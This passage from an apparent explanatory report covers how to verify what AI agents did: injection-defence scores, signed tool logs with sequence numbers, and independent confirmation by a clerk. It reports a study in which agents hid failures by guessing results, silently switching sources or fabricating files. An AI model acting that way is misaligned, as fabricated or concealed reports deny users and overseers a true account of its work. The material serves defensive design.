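Negative scores count as zero, so a defence that blocks everything or allows everything scores 0. The best defence scored 84.2 on average, but ranged from 60.8 to 100 across five splits of the data. Its score fell to 56.9 on cases unlike those in training. Even with a score of 84.2, the defence could be hard to use where attacks are rare. If one call in 1,000 were malicious, about 98 per cent of the calls it blocked would be harmless.

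### Evidence that the agent and its tools cannot write

An agent's own account of a run is not independent evidence either. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models under conditions that prevented them from completing a task properly. The agents typically hid the failure by guessing results, switching to other sources without saying so, or fabricating local files. Instructing them not to do this reduced the behaviour only slightly. *DecepEval* (2026) is a benchmark that includes tests for fabricated tool results and concealed failures.

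A checker that reads the agent's report, or a file the agent could have created, may receive evidence made to pass the check. This can happen without an outside attacker. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) points out that when an agent reports three emails about a deadline, the user can't directly observe whether the agent called the email service. The service may also have returned something different, or the agent may have misdescribed the emails.

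A record written by the order system, in a place where the agent can only read, would settle whether a call took place. If the record has to pass through the agent to reach the checker, the order system can sign it. Lamport and colleagues explain that a signature made with a simple arithmetic code is enough to guard against random malfunction, since a malfunctioning processor is very unlikely to produce the right number by accident, but guarding against malicious intelligence requires cryptography. Each record also needs a sequence number, or an adversary could present an old "pass" as a new one.

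A genuine log from the order system can prove that the agent wrote an address, but not that the customer lives there. If the reader supplied an old address, the log will accurately record it. The checker therefore needs a separate source for the fact that the plan's goal depends on.

For example, a clerk could look up the order directly and phone the customer to confirm the address. If the clerk always confirms a correct address and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of incorrect ones, a confirmation raises the plan's success probability from 0.171 to 0.95, even if one adversary controls both the reader and the checking tool. The clerk must get the phone number from somewhere other than the customer database, because an adversary who can change what the reader returns may also be able to change the number.
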